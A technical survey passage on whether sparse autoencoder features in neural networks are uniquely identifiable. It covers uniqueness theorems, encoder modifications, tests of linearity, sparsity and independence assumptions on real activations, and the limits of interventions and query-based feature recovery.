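Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still use different latents for the same activation. In the simplest case of Nelson and colleagues' proof, the dictionary has four atoms in a plane, such as

(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5.

The activation (3, 3) is the sum of the first two atoms, each multiplied by 3, and also the sum of the last two, each multiplied by √5. Both codes are exact and have two active latents, so two training runs can learn to use different pairs.

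The restricted isometry property would exclude such a dictionary, but nobody can check it for every set of atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data. For two randomly chosen activations, let S be the set of atoms active in either. The dictionary satisfies the approximate restricted isometry property if, for almost every such S, the usual inequality with constant δ holds for every code that uses only atoms in S.

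To measure this on a trained SAE, they average the squared deviations from 1 of the eigenvalues of the table of inner products between the atoms in S. For atoms of length 1, this equals

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S. Instead of comparing pairs of activations, they take the 2k largest encoder outputs for a single activation, which tends to select atoms that are easy to confuse. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, R is about 0.10. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, it was 0.18.

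The near-identifiability theorem compares two SAEs that both satisfy the approximate condition with some δ below 1. It also assumes:

- For each atom, some pair of supports has only that atom in common. For any two atoms, there are also two supports with nothing in common, each containing one of them.
- On each support, the coefficients vary enough to fill a region with positive volume.
- The activations are bounded, and each code has the best coefficients for its active atoms.
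- Both SAEs reconstruct every activation to within a small error ε.

Under these conditions, the dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs nearly agree, up to order and sign, and the differences vanish as ε approaches zero. The proof matches the supports of the two SAEs and intersects their subspaces, much as Hillar and Sommer's proof does. The new theorem does not require every combination of atoms to occur, but it does not cover SAEs that violate the isometry condition. Nested features violate the new theorem's first assumption, as they do in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem.

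While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof checker, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. The proof requires varied activations that share a support in both SAEs, but the original assumption guaranteed a shared support in only one. The condition on volume fixes this. Lean has checked the main argument in a version without probabilities, but not the step that derives suitable activations from the new assumption.

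With 40 active atoms, the theorem requires the error ε to be less than 0.7% of the largest activation's length, even if all the other constants take their best possible values. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia had typical errors of about 40% of an activation's length.

### Three changes to the autoencoder

The theorem motivated three changes to the TopK SAE:

1. AbsTopK keeps the k outputs with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative and a feature that runs in both directions needs only one atom.
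2. A penalty on R(S) discourages overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together.
3. A five-step encoder replaces the usual single step. Starting from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0, it repeatedly computes

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Hz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b)),

where H is a learned matrix. This lets the encoder correct for interference from atoms that it has already selected.

Nelson and colleagues tested these changes on artificial data generated from random atoms and on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, using the running example's sizes in both tests. The table shows the squared reconstruction error, the average cosine between paired atoms, and the overlap of the supports.

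| SAE | Artificial: error | Atoms | Supports | Pythia: error | Atoms | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With penalty and five steps | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, the three changes together made the runs agree almost perfectly. Much of the improvement came from allowing negative coefficients. The true coefficients had both signs, so a TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 latents to represent both directions of every atom. The penalty had almost no effect because random atoms already overlap very little.

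The remaining disagreement came from the encoders. When Nelson and colleagues applied orthogonal matching pursuit to the AbsTopK dictionaries, the supports overlapped by 0.91, compared with 0.49 when they used the SAEs' own encoders. The five-step encoder closed this gap. Its typical error was still about 3% of an activation's length, so SAEs can agree well beyond the range the theorem covers.

On both Pythia and DINOv2, a vision model, the five-step encoder had the lowest error but also the lowest agreement, for atoms and for supports. Orthogonal matching pursuit also reduced agreement on Pythia. With the AbsTopK dictionaries, its supports overlapped by 0.40, compared with 0.63 for the one-step encoders. Some of the agreement between ordinary SAEs may therefore come from the simplicity of their encoders rather than from the data.

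The artificial data had an exact 40-sparse solution, so two runs with almost no error both had to be close to it. On Pythia, every SAE left at least 15% of the squared length unexplained, and two runs could reach the same error with different dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck at different solutions, and add that the SAEs may have too few latents. Another possibility is that no dictionary of 4,096 atoms describes Pythia's activations well with only 40 active at a time. The runs would then have no nearly exact solution to converge on, and a more flexible encoder could fit the same activations in more ways. The experiments do not separate these explanations, but they show that, on real activations, a lower reconstruction error need not bring an SAE closer to a unique dictionary.

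### Constraining the dictionary

Researchers can also make runs agree more by restricting what an SAE can learn. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among live latents, the share that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 latents active per input, the penalty left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 latents alive. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, but they did not train an unpenalised SAE of that size for comparison.

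In Fel and colleagues' Archetypal SAE, every atom is a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. To keep this practical, they first summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster centres and average those. A relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance away from its average. On DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for a TopK SAE, and both explained about 89% of the variance.

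Some of this stability comes from how the dictionary is initialized. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at a particular cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres begin with identical dictionaries. The relaxed dictionary also contains at least two atoms whose absolute cosine similarity is 0.97, and atoms that similar can make codes unstable even when the dictionary is stable.

Tests with known objects provide better evidence. Fel and colleagues made images that each combined four objects from a set of 9 to 20, then trained SAEs on a vision model's activations for those images. On DINOv2, the relaxed Archetypal SAE's best latent for each object detected whether the object was present with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. The improvement is substantial, since always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set. It may not carry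 over to language models, because Gerasimov and colleagues could not get Archetypal SAEs to reconstruct text activations competitively.

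## How far real activations meet the assumptions

Two SAEs trained on the same activations may disagree because training went wrong or because the activations have no unique dictionary. The second explanation becomes more likely if real activations violate the assumptions of the uniqueness theorems. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from SAEs, which build in several of the same assumptions, so measurements made without SAEs are stronger evidence.

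### Exact linear sums

The theorems assume that x = Az, either exactly or with a small error, but real SAEs have large errors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), an SAE with about 74,000 latents, 160 of them active, explained 85% of the variance in activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The unexplained 15% corresponds to an error about 39% as long as a typical activation, measured from the mean. In the running example, Nelson and colleagues' theorem about agreement between SAEs applies only if this figure is below 1%.

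Gao and colleagues found that the error levels off above zero as SAEs gain more latents, and they suspected that activations contain something denser than sparse features, such as Gaussian noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the activation, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE.

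Features missing from an SAE's dictionary would make part of its error linearly predictable from the activation, because the inner product of a feature's direction with the activation gives a rough estimate of the feature's strength. The predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew, as expected if they were learning more of these features. The predictable error is therefore compatible with a linear model whose dictionary is still incomplete.

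The rest of the SAE error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, is harder to explain. In middle layers, this error stayed about the same size as the number of latents grew at a fixed sparsity. Choosing the active latents with a stronger algorithm, gradient pursuit, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part.

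Nonlinear error can arise without nonlinear features. Suppose an activation x is a sparse sum plus independent noise, both spread evenly over all dimensions, and the noise makes up 15% of the variance. An SAE that recovers the sparse sum perfectly leaves the noise as its error. The best linear prediction of the noise is 0.15x, which explains 15% of the noise's variance, so the other 85% counts as nonlinear error, however many latents the SAE has. But when Engels and colleagues added the nonlinear error back to an SAE's output, Gemma's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that error, so if that error is noise, it still affects the model's predictions.

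A test of additivity that doesn't use an SAE gives a more favourable result. In language models, the activations for the seven weekdays lie in calendar order around a circle in one plane. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. If an activation is the sum of a context part and a weekday part, changing the context should shift all seven days by the same amount. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for one weekday were typically 0.65 circle radii from their average. Subtracting each context's average over the seven days reduced this distance to 0.23. A common shift therefore accounted for almost 90% of the variance within a weekday, although the test covers only one plane and one kind of word.

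### One direction per feature

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be separate features if they varied independently, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle could not, because each limits the values of the other.

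To find multidimensional features, they clustered SAE atoms by cosine similarity and examined the activations that each cluster reconstructed. In GPT-2 small they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 clusters, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. They found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

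A circle does not violate x = Az. If a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1 in its plane, every point on a circle of radius r is

r cos θ · a + r sin θ · b.

But any other perpendicular pair in the plane works just as well, so the data determine only the plane. The same is true of features that are always active together. A concept that varies along a more complicated curve can likewise have an identifiable subspace without identifiable axes.

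Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that activations for ages, temperatures, colours and years lie along curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They used principal components to find the curves, then tested how SAEs represent them. Ideally, a curve that spans three dimensions needs only three latents, but the SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant latents, most of them active on only a stretch of it. Some latents for years fired on years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade.

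Many such divisions of a curve can fit about equally well, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason training runs disagree. It would also explain why runs sometimes recover the same subspace with different atoms. However, how an SAE divides a curve also depends on its settings. On artificial data with known shapes, SAEs came closest to the ideal when the number of active latents was near the number of shapes in each activation, and allowing more active latents produced redundant ones.

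The curves don't depend on SAEs, but researchers draw them through a limited number of observed averages. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested whether activations ever occupy the space between neighbouring weekdays, which lie 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle. Adding a clock time to a prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed Llama's predicted hour by at most about a minute. A change of the same size along a direction outside the plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

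When a prompt made two days plausible, activations stayed near one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt clearly indicated one day. When activations were moved around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the steps had little effect near each weekday and a large effect between weekdays. Weekdays therefore look more like seven separate features than one continuous circular feature.

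This interpretation is better for identifiability, even though seven atoms in so few dimensions are linearly dependent and violate the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker condition applies only to the atoms in pairs of supports that occur. If only one weekday is active at a time, each such pair contains at most two weekdays, and their atoms are linearly independent.

The result may not extend to continuous concepts such as temperature or colour. Bhalla and colleagues did find that Llama's output changed smoothly when they moved activations along curves for these concepts at layer 19. But this is weak evidence, because Gupta and colleagues also found smooth changes for weekdays when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, though not at layer 2.

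A concept may also have several directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* compares SAEs trained separately on image and text embeddings. The activities of one pair of baseball latents had a correlation of 0.67, but the latents' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Two SAEs trained on identical data also differ, so some of this gap may come from the SAEs. Under the theorems, the image and text directions would count as two features.

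### Sparsity and firing rates

The number of active latents is weak evidence of sparsity, because researchers usually choose it. How activity is distributed among the latents is more informative. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of public SAEs by how often they fire and found that the rates closely follow a power law. For activations of GPT-2's width, the i-th most common latent fires on a fraction of tokens close to

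pᵢ = c / (i + 6.8),

where c is a constant. The rarest latents fire even less often than this.

In the running example, the rates must add up to 40, which gives c ≈ 6.3. The most common feature is then active on 81% of tokens, the median one on 0.31% and the rarest on 0.15%. Most features are therefore sparse, but 56 of the 4,096 are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these account for about 14 of the 40 features active at a time.

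The retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that dense latents reflect the activations themselves. They found dense latents that track a token's position, others that promote next words starting with a particular letter and, near the end of Gemma 2 2B, some that affect how uncertain the model's prediction is. A model could plausibly represent these things on a large share of tokens.

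Some dense latents seem to change meaning from text to text. Two opposite latents tracked "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one passage, but "healthcare" and "press conference" in another. Sun and colleagues pushed activations along such directions and had a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. About 2 to 5% of the judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. So a direction can be identifiable without having one fixed meaning, although these directions may represent something abstract that the judge did not recognise.

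A few dense features do not necessarily prevent unique codes, because they only modestly increase the number of active atoms. They are a bigger problem for theorems that assume features are rarely active together. The recovery theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* requires every feature to be active on far less than 1.6% of the inputs where any other is active. Under the power law, almost 400 of the 4,096 features exceed this limit even if all features are independent.

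### Independence and richness

To measure dependence between latents, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct dependence between two latents. If latents were independent, every Jᵢⱼ would be zero. In Llama, the couplings were strong among latents for the same concept, such as colours, weekdays or temperatures, and weak between concepts.

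Some of this dependence comes from the SAE. If it divides one temperature curve among several latents, those latents exclude each other even if the model has only one temperature feature. But nested concepts, such as dogs and golden retrievers, are dependent in the text itself.

As for richness, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's theorem for coefficients of 1 and −1 requires every set of three features to occur together sometimes. If features are independent and follow the power law, features i, j and l meet about

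10⁹ · c³ / ((i + 6.8)(j + 6.8)(l + 6.8))

times in a billion tokens. The following estimates assume 40 active features at every dictionary size.

| Number of features | How often the median feature is active | Times that three features of this frequency meet in a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.31% | 29 |
| 32,768 | 0.029% | 0.024 |
| 16 million | 0.000034% | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In the running example, even the three rarest features would be active together about four times. With 32,768 features, three median ones would be active together once in about 41 billion tokens, and only about 7% of triples would be expected to do so at least once per billion tokens. Even if 128 features were active at once, the median triple would be active together less than once per billion tokens.

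These estimates are optimistic for the rarest features, which fire less often than the power law predicts. Dependence between features can raise or lower the counts. Features for "Paris", "France" and "capital city" would fire together far more often than independent features, while mutually exclusive features would never fire together.

Garfinkle and Hillar's condition is easier to satisfy. It requires that no other feature appear in every support that contains a given feature. A feature active on 0.029% of tokens occurs 290,000 times in a billion tokens, so it has many chances to appear without any particular other feature. Child features still fail the condition, because they are active only when their parents are. The theorem also requires many activations with exactly the same support, which are probably very rare when 40 features are active at once.

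### Random baselines and artificial data

SAEs could score well on real activations without finding the model's features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with partly random SAEs. In one baseline, the atoms kept their random starting directions throughout training. In another, the encoder stayed random. In a third, called soft-frozen, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

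On Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen SAE, 60% for the one with a fixed encoder, and 58% for the one with completely fixed atoms. The baselines came close to the fully trained SAE on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting properties of text from single latents (0.69 against 0.72), and did as well on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

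Some of that 58% requires no structure in the activations. The best 160 of 73,728 random atoms would explain roughly 40% of the squared length of a random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The soft-frozen atoms can also still learn a lot. If their starting directions are uniformly random, the atom that starts closest to a given feature can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.67 with it. These scores barely distinguish a rough approximation of the features from a much better one. The result therefore doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

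Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on exact sums of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. The features were independent, and the SAEs had the correct sparsity and number of latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. When feature frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common. Song and colleagues saw a similar drop in recovery beyond the most common groups of features in artificial data with a steep power law.

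This test is harder than the running example, with 32 features per dimension instead of about five. The rough formula for basis pursuit predicts reliable codes only up to 14 active features, even when the dictionary is known. TopK still succeeded with equal frequencies, so the data can contain enough information to find the directions. The other three types left a large share of the variance unexplained even though the data were exactly linear, so a large unexplained share is not evidence against linearity.

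*SynthSAEBench* adds correlations and hierarchies to artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Its SAEs have 4,096 latents, each treated as a detector for the feature closest to its direction. The best SAE type averaged an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no missed or false detections. Supervised linear classifiers scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them more accurately. As superposition increased, SAEs that choose their latents one at a time explained more variance but matched the true features less well.

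The benchmark paper concludes that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear model. That follows for the benchmark's data, but real activations may also violate the linear model. Poor SAE results on a language model could therefore come from either cause or both.

### The evidence for each assumption

| Assumption | Results that need it | What researchers have measured | Verdict |
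|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sums with little or no error | Nearly all uniqueness and recovery theorems | SAEs often leave 10 to 15% of the variance unexplained, part of it not linearly predictable; context and weekday mostly add up | Roughly met, but not closely enough for the theorems |
| One direction per feature | Dictionary learning and ICA | Circles and curves for some concepts; weekdays behave like seven separate states | Roughly met for weekdays, unknown for continuous concepts |
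| Few active features | Theorems about sparse codes and dictionaries | Most latents fire rarely, but a few dozen may be dense; researchers usually choose the total | Roughly met |
| A well-conditioned dictionary (spark or restricted isometry) | Unique codes, most dictionary theorems | Trained atoms overlap more than random ones, and many dictionaries contain nearly opposite pairs | Violated by opposite pairs, otherwise unknown |
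| Independent features or random supports | ICA, most polynomial-time algorithms, several SAE theorems | Strong couplings between related latents; nested concepts in text | Violated |
| Every combination of k features occurs | Hillar and Sommer; the first theorem of Peng and colleagues | Estimated frequencies make even many triples too rare | Violated |
| Each feature's supports share no other feature | Garfinkle and Hillar | Nested features fail; other features have many chances to occur apart | Violated for nested features, unknown for the rest |
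| Strengths vary enough | Garfinkle and Hillar; Peng and colleagues; Nelson and colleagues | Weekday activations weaken as a prompt becomes less certain | Met in this example, unknown in general |
| Coefficients with random signs | Many polynomial-time algorithms | Most SAEs allow only nonnegative coefficients, so they cannot test this | Unknown |

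## Features of the data and features the network uses

Even if a layer's activations met every condition of the uniqueness theorems, so that only one dictionary fitted them, its atoms would describe regularities in the activations without showing where those regularities come from. Some come from facts about the world, such as golden retrievers being dogs. Others depend on the training text. For example, "Paris" appears near "France" more often in travel guides than in novels. Later layers use other directions in their computations, and only these directions show how the network arrives at its output.

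A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still reflect the structure of its input text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual scores for SAE latents do not separate trained language models from random ones. An accurate description of when a latent fires may therefore describe the text rather than anything the model learned.

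### Same activations, different features

Suppose two networks share their first layers, which turn a picture into the activation (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the amount of cat and x₂ the amount of car. Some pictures contain only a cat, some only a car and some both, so the sparsest dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). From this activation, network A outputs ReLU(x₁ − 1) and network B outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

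| Activation | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), cat only | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2), car only | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 2), both | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 3), both, with less cat and more car | 1 | 4 |

Network A does not respond to cars, although "car" is an identifiable atom. Network B responds only to the total, whose direction (1, 1) is not an atom. A method that uses only the activations gives the same answer for both networks, however much data it has, so it cannot determine which features either network uses.

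The example is somewhat artificial because ordinary training adjusts all layers together. If the task doesn't require information about cars, training does little to keep that information in the activations. Training on a task might therefore bring the features of the activations closer to those the output depends on.

### When training on labels recovers the true features

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network that learns to predict labels ends up representing the variables behind them. An unknown invertible function turns n true features z into an input, and the network turns the input into an activation h(z) with d numbers. A final matrix U gives each label a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The central assumption is that the true probabilities have the same form:

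p(label | z) = softmax(Wz).

Let r be the rank of W after subtracting its average row from every row. This rank is the number of independent combinations of features that affect the labels. Zhou and Klindt also assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

If d ≥ r, the activation must then be

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with Uν(z) = 0.

The loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. For any two labels, the logarithm of the ratio of their true probabilities is assumed to be linear in z, and the network computes the same quantity as a linear function of h(z). Since the two must be equal for every pair of labels, the part of h(z) that affects the predictions through U is linear in z. Training on labels can therefore undo a nonlinear mixture of features, which is impossible if the features are only assumed to be independent. But the linearity comes from the assumption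 about the probabilities, and a different relation between features and labels would give a different result.

The term ν(z) can be any function of the features, because U's output does not depend on it. An SAE trained on h(z) would be fitted to this term too. So even in this favourable setting, activations can contain features that do not affect the output.

If d < r, the network cannot match all the probabilities, and the best encoder is generally nonlinear. This theorem requires the features to fill a region with positive volume. Exactly sparse features lie in lower-dimensional subspaces, so the theorem does not establish what a layer that is too narrow does with them.

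Linear recovery still leaves the features mixed by A. To get one feature per neuron, Zhou and Klindt assume that the label is drawn first and sets the rate of each feature's exponential distribution. All labels are equally common, and the product of the rates is the same for every label, which makes the log-probabilities linear in z. They also assume as many neurons as features (d = n = r). If activations are nonnegative, their variance within each label is fixed, and the network has the lowest energy (the average of ‖h‖²) among the solutions, then each neuron represents a single feature.

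To see why, suppose two features z₁ and z₂ each have mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron equal to z₁ has an energy of 2, its variance plus its squared mean. The mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of √2, so its energy is 3. The difference (z₁ − z₂)/√2 has an energy of only 1, but the first condition rules it out because it is sometimes negative.

The result for superposition assumes instead that the labels depend on the features only through the r numbers A*z, where r can be smaller than the number of features n. If at most k features are active and spark(A*) > 2k, the learned matrix A has the same spark as A*, because it must send exactly the same combinations of features to zero. By the spark theorem, the part of the activation that U reads then has only one k-sparse code.

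This superposition is part of the assumed relation between features and labels, not a way for the network to save space. The spark condition also requires every feature to affect the labels, since a feature with no effect would give A* a column of zeros. Learning A from the activations also requires rich enough data.

The synthetic tests mostly agree with the theory. Only exponential features combined with ReLU outputs produced one feature per neuron, although every combination tested recovered the features up to linear mixing. With r = 8, a nonlinear encoder did better than a linear one in layers with fewer than eight dimensions, and both had almost no error in layers with eight or more. For sparse features, a supervised sparse solver recovered the codes almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true features when one was active at a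 time and did worse when more were active, as expected if finding A is the hard part.

The true features of real networks are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested whether neurons that are easier to interpret have closer matches in other networks, as they should if neurons represent true features. This held for all 12 ordered pairs of four vision networks and, more weakly, for three small language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations between ease of interpretation and closeness of match were positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31). The evidence is indirect, because simple properties that every network detects would also be easy to interpret and match, whether or not they are true features.

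### What queries and later weights add

A researcher with access to a network can replace an activation with any vector and record the output. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, shows how much such queries reveal when the output is a sum of responses to single directions:

f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + … + σₙ(vₙ · x).

Networks A and B both have this form with n = 1, but their directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, so a researcher can distinguish them by querying them. The number of directions, n, can exceed the number of dimensions. The theorem requires that no two directions are nearly parallel or opposite, that every response has a bounded slope, and that the measured outputs are accurate enough. Under these conditions, a polynomial number of queries is enough to recover every direction with a clearly nonlinear response, up to sign. The data need not be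 sparse or rich, because the researcher chooses the inputs.

Liu's algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which expresses f as a combination of waves. A response to vᵢ · x changes only along vᵢ, so its waves all point along that line. The waves of f therefore lie on n lines through the origin of frequency space. The algorithm estimates how much of f lies in a region of this space, discards regions with almost nothing in them, and subdivides the rest until only narrow regions around the lines remain.

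Linear responses add up to a single linear function, so their separate directions cannot be recovered from the sum. The theorem's limit on slopes also matters for uniqueness because it excludes squared responses, whose slopes grow without limit. Two squared responses do not determine their directions, since the rotation that makes two Gaussian sources inseparable also leaves a sum of two squares unchanged.

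Features interact across several of a language model's later layers, so those layers are not a sum of this kind. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) extends query-based recovery to networks with several layers, but only for a restricted class with polynomial activation functions. Queries may also include vectors that no text produces.

The directions that later layers read can differ from the atoms, even when the network uses exactly the features in the dictionary. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the coefficient of the first atom in an activation (x₁, x₂) is x₁ − x₂. A later layer that uses only this feature must read the direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the atom (1, 0).

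The weights of later layers contain the same information, so no queries are needed. In the example with coloured shapes, the sparsest dictionary can consist of atoms such as "blue square". If a later neuron responds equally to all blue shapes and to nothing else, the network is using "blue". Shi and colleagues describe two families of methods that take the computation into account: functional replacement, which includes transcoders, and parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into components. Transcoders are still trained to produce sparse codes, though, so they could also learn "blue square".

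### What interventions can and cannot identify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about a network by the evidence they need. An activation may predict that a model will refuse a request, but this shows only an association. Changing the activation and observing more refusals shows an effect on the tested prompts. A claim about what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt is counterfactual and needs still more evidence. By this standard, an SAE's reconstruction is evidence of association only.

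Testing whether a latent is associated with labels in the data does not show whether the network uses it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared 512 latents with artificial copies that had no link to sentiment labels, and kept the 129 latents whose association with the labels was stronger than that of their copies. The labels describe film reviews, not the model's output, so the test does not show that Pythia-70M uses those latents. The other latents may well represent something other than sentiment.

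Interventions also fail to distinguish some vectors. In network B, once the total exceeds 1, adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the output by the same amount as adding (0, 1). Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) state the general result in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small vector v changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's slopes. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect.

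The experiments on Llama and Qwen models are less convincing than the algebra. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector changed trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. But a random direction in thousands of dimensions overlaps little with anything that later layers use, so the scores would probably change little even if those layers ignored no direction completely. Two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 also gave similar scores, which may only mean that neither changed the sentiment much.

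*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an intervention can even create an effect that the network does not normally produce. Suppose that on ordinary inputs the activation (x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) when a feature is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, and that later layers use only x₂. Copying the component along (1, 1) from the first activation into the second gives (½, ½). The output changes because x₂ is no longer 0, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network uses the feature.

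*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) cites a finding that the latents that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output.

Changing the text instead of the activation can help identify directions. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train autoencoders on differences between the activations of paired texts, so concepts that stay the same cancel out. The directions of the concepts that change are identifiable if they are linearly independent, the changes vary continuously, and, for any two concepts, each sometimes changes without the other. Because the directions must be linearly independent, the method can handle at most as many changing concepts as the activations have dimensions.

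For nested features, such as "dog" and "golden retriever", pairs of activations could provide evidence that single activations don't. If replacing a golden retriever with a poodle leaves the strength of "dog" unchanged, the difference between the two activations reflects the change in breed but not "dog". This identifies a direction, but it doesn't show that later layers use it.

### An audit of recovered features

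Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, intervened on SAEs trained on a tiny network that stores 22 known features in eight dimensions. For each feature, Bal chose the latent whose atom had the largest absolute cosine with the feature's direction. Bal then tested whether this latent fired when only that feature was present, and whether setting the latent to zero changed the network's output.

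In a good SAE with four active latents, all 22 features had a cosine of at least 0.90 with an atom, but two of the matched latents never fired for their feature despite cosines above 0.999. In a poor SAE with 13 active latents, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired for their feature. The abstract describes these 17 as 77% of the recovered features, but only one of them reached the 0.90 threshold. In a more controlled rerun, the matched latent never fired for 3 of 18 recovered features in the poor SAE and again for 2 of 22 in the good one.

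All five silent matches in the rerun had the same cause. In each case, the network stored two features in opposite directions, and the SAE had one atom for both. Since the atom's latent could not be negative, it fired for only one of them. Setting the latent to zero had no effect on the other feature because the latent was already zero when that feature was present. But pushing the activation backwards along the atom strongly raised that feature's output, with little effect on the rest. The network therefore uses the feature, but the SAE's encoder does not detect it.

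Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. One of the seven matched latents never fired, but seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Several explanations of one computation

Even complete access to a network may not be enough to identify a single explanation of what it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the intermediate steps differ.

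Méloux and colleagues found 85 different subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. On average, each subnetwork had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps, checking that changes to those neurons had the predicted effects. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. Larger networks had more possible explanations, while networks trained on several functions at once had fewer.

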